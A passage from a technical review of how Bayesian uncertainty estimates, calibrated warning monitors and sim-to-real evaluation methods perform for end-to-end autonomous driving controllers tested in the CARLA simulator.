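F₃ = 10 × precision × recall / (9 × precision + recall)

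F₃ gives recall much more weight than precision because a missed failure is worse than a false alarm. A predictor with a precision of 0.4 and a recall of 0.9 has an F₃ of 0.80. Swapping the two values lowers it to 0.42. The table shows percentages averaged over all conditions and over warnings one, two and three seconds before the failure.

| Predictor | Precision | Recall | F₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
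| MC dropout, 32 samples | 37 | 92 | 76 |
| MC dropout, 128 samples | 36 | 88 | 74 |
| Ensemble of 5 networks | 78 | 94 | 90 |
| Ensemble of 50 networks | 96 | 94 | 94 |
| SelfOracle | 60 | 79 | 75 |

The high recall supports the driving paper's central idea that uncertainty tends to rise before a failure, and it does so across many more conditions than a single obstacle. The low precision of MC dropout is a problem for a system that acts on every alarm, because nearly two out of three alarms would slow or stop the car unnecessarily. Taking 128 samples instead of 32 did not help, and extra samples cannot correct a poor approximation to the posterior.

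SelfOracle, an older method, trains a second network to compress and rebuild images of normal driving, and treats a badly rebuilt image as a sign of danger. It doesn't use the internal workings of the driving network. Its average F₃ is almost the same as that of MC dropout, and Grewal and colleagues found no statistically significant difference. MC dropout, a Bayesian method, therefore had no clear advantage over checking whether the image looked unusual. Ensembles did have a clear advantage, and a group of five took only 2.5 milliseconds per image, compared with 13.6 for MC dropout with 32 samples.

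Recall for MC dropout with 32 samples fell from 98% one second before a failure to 83% at three seconds, and to 63% in moderately bad weather. Earlier work cited in the paper suggests that a car at 30 miles per hour needs about three seconds to avoid a failure. The tests did not include VI or HMC, and the failures were departures from the track, not collisions, so the results apply most directly to the 2018 study and to the MC dropout controller.

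Averages like these depend on how often uncertainty and error coincide in the test set. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Uncertainty Quantification-Based Misbehavior Predictors for Autonomous Driving Systems*, built a program that generates images on which an MC dropout controller is either uncertain but steers correctly or certain but steers wrongly. The uncertain but correct cases alone lowered one predictor's F₃ by 18 points.

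In the driving paper's system, an uncertain but correct decision would cause a needless stop. A certain but wrong decision is more dangerous, because η₂ would be high and the car would continue at full speed. The drop shows that a good score on ordinary test drives can hide difficult cases, but it does not indicate how common they are on a road, because the program searches for them deliberately.

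### Calibrated warnings

The paper connects uncertainty to crashes only through thresholds that its authors chose. It does not fit a crash probability to the uncertainty values, so an η₂ of 0.6 does not correspond to any particular chance of avoiding a crash. The bound on sampling error also does not limit the share of crashes that a threshold of 0.6 would miss.

Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2025), in *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?*, use a car's recent camera images and control commands to estimate the probability that it will be safe a set number of steps later. They require this estimate to be calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the cases given an 80% chance of safety should turn out safe. To check this, they group similar predictions, compare each group's average prediction with its share of safe outcomes, and calculate a margin for the gap between the two. The margin applies to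 group averages, so it gives no guarantee for a single image. Unlike a threshold fitted to normal driving, the method also needs many recorded examples of unsafe outcomes.

Their margin comes from conformal calibration, which turns any model's scores into decisions with a known error rate. *Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Marques, Fang and colleagues, 2026) applied it to collision warnings in CARLA. The monitor is a vision-language model, a general-purpose network that answers questions about images. It receives the front camera's view with the car's planned path drawn on it, and predicts whether following that path for 2.5 seconds would cause a collision.

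In its basic form, the calibration uses a set of paths that led to collisions and scores each one as 1 minus the model's estimated probability of danger. A high score means the model underestimated the danger. Suppose there are 99 such paths and the aim is to miss at most 10% of dangerous ones. The threshold is then the 90th smallest score, and the monitor flags every new path with a score at or below it. If a new dangerous path comes from the same source as the 99, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so the monitor has at least a 90% chance of flagging it.

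This argument holds even for a poor model, but a poor model meets the target only by flagging many safe paths as well. Marques and colleagues improve this trade-off by training a simple classifier on the model's internal signals and giving more weight to past examples that resemble the current scene.

The calibrated monitor flagged 89.6% of the paths that led to collisions, compared with 4.6% for the same model without calibration. With a second model, the figures were 88.4% and 39.1%. But calibration also increased the first model's false alarms from 0.3% to 51.8% of safe paths. The test included 2,489 dangerous and 12,832 safe paths, so only about one in four of that model's alarms was correct after calibration. The measured 89.6% is close to the 90% target, but the guarantee doesn't strictly hold because it assumes that the examples are interchangeable. Many of the images came from the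 same drives, and the test scenarios differed from those used for calibration.

The study's lesson for the driving paper is that a model's confidence can be a very poor guide to danger until it is checked against actual collisions. The same procedure could set a threshold for η₂. The first-stage runs already include crashes with the uncertainty recorded at every step. Each run would count as one example, which avoids the problem of related images, and its score would be the lowest η₂ before the last moment when braking could prevent the collision. With 99 crashes, a rule that stops the car when η₂ falls to the 90th smallest of these scores would trigger in time for at least 90% of crashes, on average, in new runs of the same scenario. A different road or obstacle would require calibrating the threshold on new crashes.

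## Testing the controllers on a roundabout in changed weather

A car that steers well on its own, especially in conditions that differ from its training, needs its warning system less often. Michelmore and colleagues tested how well their controllers steered in such conditions on a roundabout. The car starts about 10 metres from the entrance. For the training data, CARLA's autopilot drove the route in clear weather and took the first exit. The researchers then ran each controller in different weather and counted a run as safe if the car never left the safety boundaries they had drawn along the route.

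The table gives the estimated η₁, the probability of a safe run. The figures for all weather have an error margin of 0.05.

| Training method | Clear weather | All weather except rain | All weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | Below 1.00 | Not reported | 0.766 |
| VI | Below 1.00 | Not reported | 0.91 |
| MC dropout | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.58 |

These scores measure lane keeping, not collisions. VI failed mainly by veering into the centre lane of the roundabout, which counts as unsafe even if the lane is empty.

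### The share of rain in the score

The paper mentions three conditions: clear weather, dimmer afternoon light and rain. If each counts for a third of the score, the MC dropout controller had no safe runs in rain. Its scores in the two dry conditions average 0.87, for a total of 1.74. Its average of 0.58 over all three conditions also gives a total of 1.74, which leaves 0 for rain. This is an inference, because the paper gives neither the weights nor a separate score for rain, but it fits the paper's description of the failure in rain as catastrophic. If rain made up less than a third of the runs, even a complete failure in rain would not have lowered the average to 0.58.

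The overall figure therefore depends heavily on the mix of weather. If it rained in 10% of runs, the MC dropout controller would score 0.9 × 0.87, or about 0.78. VI would still score higher, at least 0.88, regardless of the weather in which its failures occurred.

The other two methods, HMC and MC dropout, could change order under a different mix of weather. Without rain, MC dropout would score 0.87. HMC would score less, because it was below 1.00 in clear weather and slightly below MC dropout's calculated score of 0.74 in the afternoon. HMC was the safer of the two overall only because so many of the runs were in rain. With separate scores for each type of weather, readers could weight them by how often each type occurs in a real climate.

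### Why the most faithful posterior was not the safest driver

HMC should approximate the true posterior most closely, but its controller left the boundaries more often than VI's, so an accurate posterior over the weights does not guarantee good steering.

Michelmore and coauthors attribute HMC's result to its high variance. Disagreement between weight samples can help raise a warning near an obstacle, but they found that it also sent more of the car's paths outside the boundaries. The controller combines its samples into one action, and they do not explain how the disagreement still affects the steering.

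Sampling noise is one possible cause. Suppose 60% of the weight samples predict a gentle turn and 40% predict a sharp one, each with near certainty. A controller that draws 11 new samples for every image would choose the sharp turn on about a quarter of images. With 101 samples, that would fall to about 2%. The paper does not state how many samples the controllers combined, so this explanation is untested.

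Another possibility is that HMC handles unfamiliar images badly because it approximates the posterior well. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021), in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, tested networks on images that differed systematically from their training images. In one example, an HMC network was more than five percentage points more accurate than an ordinary network on unaltered photographs. On heavily pixelated versions, the HMC network was 44% accurate and the ordinary network 69%.

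Their explanation is that the training data leave some weights undetermined. Suppose two inputs to a layer are always equal during training. Only the sum of their two weights then affects the output, so the data determine the sum but not the difference. HMC correctly leaves the difference as uncertain as it was under the prior, so each sample gets a random value for it. When a new image makes the two inputs unequal, these random differences disturb the output. Ordinary training avoids the problem because it penalises large weights, which pushes the undetermined difference towards zero.

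VI largely avoids it too, because of its crude approximation. It gives each weight an independent Gaussian, so it can keep the sum precise only by making both weights precise, which also narrows the difference. The exception is an input that is always zero in training. Its weight has no effect on the training data, so VI leaves that weight as uncertain as HMC does. Izmailov and coauthors compared the methods on handwritten digits, with these accuracies:

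| Test images | Ordinary training | VI | HMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 98.5% | 97.9% | 98.2% |
| Random noise | 70.6% | 62.5% | 43.2% |
| Motion blur | 86.7% | 82.2% | 82.1% |
| Changed brightness | 50.6% | 68.9% | 22.3% |

This could explain why VI did better than HMC on the roundabout. The Bayesian layers of the driving network receive features from fixed layers, and the training images came from a few scenes in one kind of weather. Some features probably varied together or stayed at zero on all of those images, and rain or dim light could break such a pattern. Izmailov and colleagues extend their argument to later layers with the example of units that output zero throughout training. If this happened on the roundabout, features that varied together are the likelier cause, because features stuck at zero would have hurt VI too. Nobody has checked the driving networks for either pattern.

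The theory does not explain why MC dropout failed in rain. Izmailov and coauthors argue that MC dropout should be largely free of the problem because its underlying network is trained in a nearly ordinary way. However, an ordinary network trained in clear weather can still fail in rain for other reasons.

MC dropout's failure in rain probably arose in its final layers. VI used the same fixed layers, and under the equal-thirds assumption it must have scored at least 0.73 in rain, since its three scores add up to 2.73 and neither of the other two can exceed 1. The features from those layers therefore still contained enough information to steer by in most rainy runs. The paper does not report how uncertain the MC dropout controller was in rain, so it is unknown whether the warning system would have stopped the car.

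Errors in driving can also compound, unlike errors in classifying still photographs. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how a controller that imitates good driving can make a small error, reach a position that is rare in its training data, and then make larger errors. A recording of an autopilot that drives the roundabout well contains few examples of a car returning from the edge of its lane, so a small loss of accuracy in rain could lead to complete failure.

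To improve HMC, Izmailov and coauthors propose a prior that allows little variation in directions where the training inputs hardly vary. This prior raised an image network's accuracy on noisy digits from 32.7% to 58.3%. The same idea could apply to the first Bayesian layer of the driving network, with the features from the fixed layers as inputs.

These results don't show that VI is the best method for driving in general, because the paper reports only one network per method on one roundabout. Its error margin covers only the random variation between runs of the same network. A second MC dropout network, trained from different starting weights, might handle rain better or fail in the afternoon. Ranking the methods would require testing several networks per method at several junctions.

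### Low scores as a guide to new training data

Michelmore and her co-authors suggest using η₁ for active learning, in which a model's performance determines what data to collect next. They think retraining the MC dropout controller in all weathers would probably give it a perfect score, but they did not test this.

The proposal can take relatively few runs, because a wide margin is enough to find the weak conditions. If γ is 0.05, a margin of 0.10 needs 185 runs per condition, compared with 738 for a margin of 0.05.

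A low score alone is not enough to tell why a controller drove badly, however. If the controller misreads wet roads, it needs training images of rain. If it drifts and cannot recover, it needs examples of recovery, which more perfect laps by the autopilot would not supply. According to Guan and coauthors, the developers of an earlier system, ChauffeurNet, added artificial deviations to its training data for this reason. If the problem is HMC's sampling noise, drawing more samples might help more than new data.

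Testers can also use the score to find weaknesses only in the conditions they choose to simulate. Once those conditions have guided training, a high score in them is weaker evidence of how a controller will perform in other conditions, so testers should keep some conditions out of the training data for a final test.

The paper states in both its introduction and conclusion that the framework can evaluate robustness to changes in weather, location and observation noise, which includes errors in the camera image, but the experiments section reports no test that varied the noise. Such a test would be easy to add by altering every image the controller receives and counting safe runs as before. It would also have helped assess HMC, which lost far more accuracy than VI on noisy digits.

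### From simulated runs to real ones

The guarantee on η₁ applies to runs in CARLA. More runs bring the estimate closer to the simulator's true value, but they don't reduce the difference between that value and the one on a real road. If a controller were safe in 99% of simulated runs and 80% of real ones, a million simulations would still give an estimate of about 99%.

Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap's *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) bounds a related gap between a simple mathematical model and a detailed simulator. In their motivating example, a small wheeled robot collided in 44 of 1,000 simulated runs because the method used to design its controller ignored randomness in the simulator. Their own method compares the model's predictions with the simulator's average behaviour at many sampled states, then fits a function that, with a chosen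 probability, bounds the difference at every state. They then design the controller to tolerate differences of that size. But they assume the simulator is close to reality, so they do not measure the gap between simulator and road.

Measuring that gap takes real trials. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, combine a small number of them with many simulations. They recreate each real trial in the simulator and record both scores. They then run further simulations and calculate

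estimated real score = average simulated score + average of (real score − simulated score)

The method averages the scores from all the simulations, then corrects that average by the mean difference between real and simulated scores in the paired trials. If the simulated average is 0.90 and the real scores in the pairs are on average 0.12 lower than the simulated ones, the estimate is 0.78. The correction removes the simulator's bias on average, however large the bias is. The method then produces a confidence interval that is valid for any number of trials.

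The interval is narrower than one from real trials alone only if the simulator predicts individual outcomes well. Suppose a car is safe in 80% of real runs, so the variance of its 0-or-1 score is 0.16. If the simulated outcome differs from the real one in 5% of pairs, the variance of the difference is about 0.05, and about a third as many real runs give the same precision. If the outcomes differ in 20% of pairs, equally often in each direction, the variance is 0.20, and the simulations make the estimate less precise.

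Badithela and coauthors tested the method on a robot arm that picked up toy kitchen items. With 60 paired trials and 700 further simulations, the average width of a 90% confidence interval fell from 0.187 to 0.16. Across the experiments where simulated and real scores were at least moderately correlated, the method reduced the number of real trials needed by 20 to 25%. In another experiment, where the correlation was about −0.05, the method gave no improvement.

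The guarantee assumes that all the environments are independent draws from the distribution of interest. The experiments only approximate this, because the objects in the extra simulations came from a separate online library. A car's real test drives would need the same mix of weather and roads as its eventual use. Extra simulations also cannot reveal a simulator flaw that does not appear in the paired trials. A flaw that affects one run in 100 has a 55% chance of appearing in none of 60 paired trials.

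In *Sim2Val*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) at NVIDIA applied a similar technique to real driving. They used a simulator that reconstructs recorded drives, so each real drive had a close simulated counterpart, and estimated the average distance to the nearest other vehicle at intersections. With 138 paired drives and 781 further simulations, the estimate was as precise as one from 807 real drives. The correlation between real and simulated distances was 0.995, far higher than in the robot-arm experiments. When they tested a walking robot, for which the correlation was only 0.07, the simulations barely improved precision.

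This large saving applies to an average distance, which is a poor guide to rare collisions. Luo and coauthors acknowledge that the method covers only averages, and that real test data often over-represent interesting or dangerous situations, which breaks the assumption that the data are independent draws from normal driving. Badithela and colleagues also object that the confidence intervals in *Sim2Val* rely on an estimated variance, which can be too low in small samples, so the intervals may contain the true value less often than they should. In a comparison between two simulators, they found signs that the problem became worse as the number of simulations grew.

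Paired runs are not always available, since a real traffic situation may be impossible to recreate. Luo, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *X4Val*, replace the matching simulation with a neural network that predicts the real score from a description of the scenario. The network can learn from simulations, older versions of the controller or drives in another city. The researchers then correct its average error using real results held out from training. This reduced the variance of the estimates by up to 38.4% in tests on driving and robot arms. The method still needs real results from the place where the car will operate, which do not exist for a controller that has only driven in CARLA.

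### Guarantees for current end-to-end systems

In a survey of work published up to June 2026, Guan and colleagues found that most public papers on end-to-end driving offer better test results rather than formal guarantees. Methods for formally verifying such large systems are much less developed than methods for comparing them on benchmarks. Guan and colleagues also note that simulators in which other vehicles react, such as CARLA, can test whether a car recovers from its own mistakes but cannot by themselves establish how it will behave on a real road.

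Guan and coauthors say the field still needs evidence such as confidence intervals on failure rates and the share of failures that a safety monitor catches. Michelmore and coauthors provided such confidence intervals in 2020 for a few simulated scenarios. Their obstacle experiment also gives a figure for the share of failures caught, though only for one hazard on one road. Almost every run without the warning system ended in a collision, and η₁ rose to 0.90 with it, so the system prevented about 90% of the collisions.

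According to the survey, practical systems are likely to combine a learned planner with a separate safety layer. The planner proposes a path, and the safety layer rejects it if it leaves the drivable area, breaks a speed limit or comes too close to another vehicle. These checks are easier with newer systems, which usually output a path, than with a controller that outputs one steering angle at a time. Uncertainty can also trigger a switch to a more cautious mode, much as η₂ does in the driving paper.

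A safety layer needs its own evaluation, because one that intervenes too often can keep the car from making progress. Guan and coauthors ask researchers to report what triggers the layer, how often it acts and how this affects the journey. They also caution that their survey covers only public research, so it may under-represent internal safety testing by companies with commercial driverless systems.
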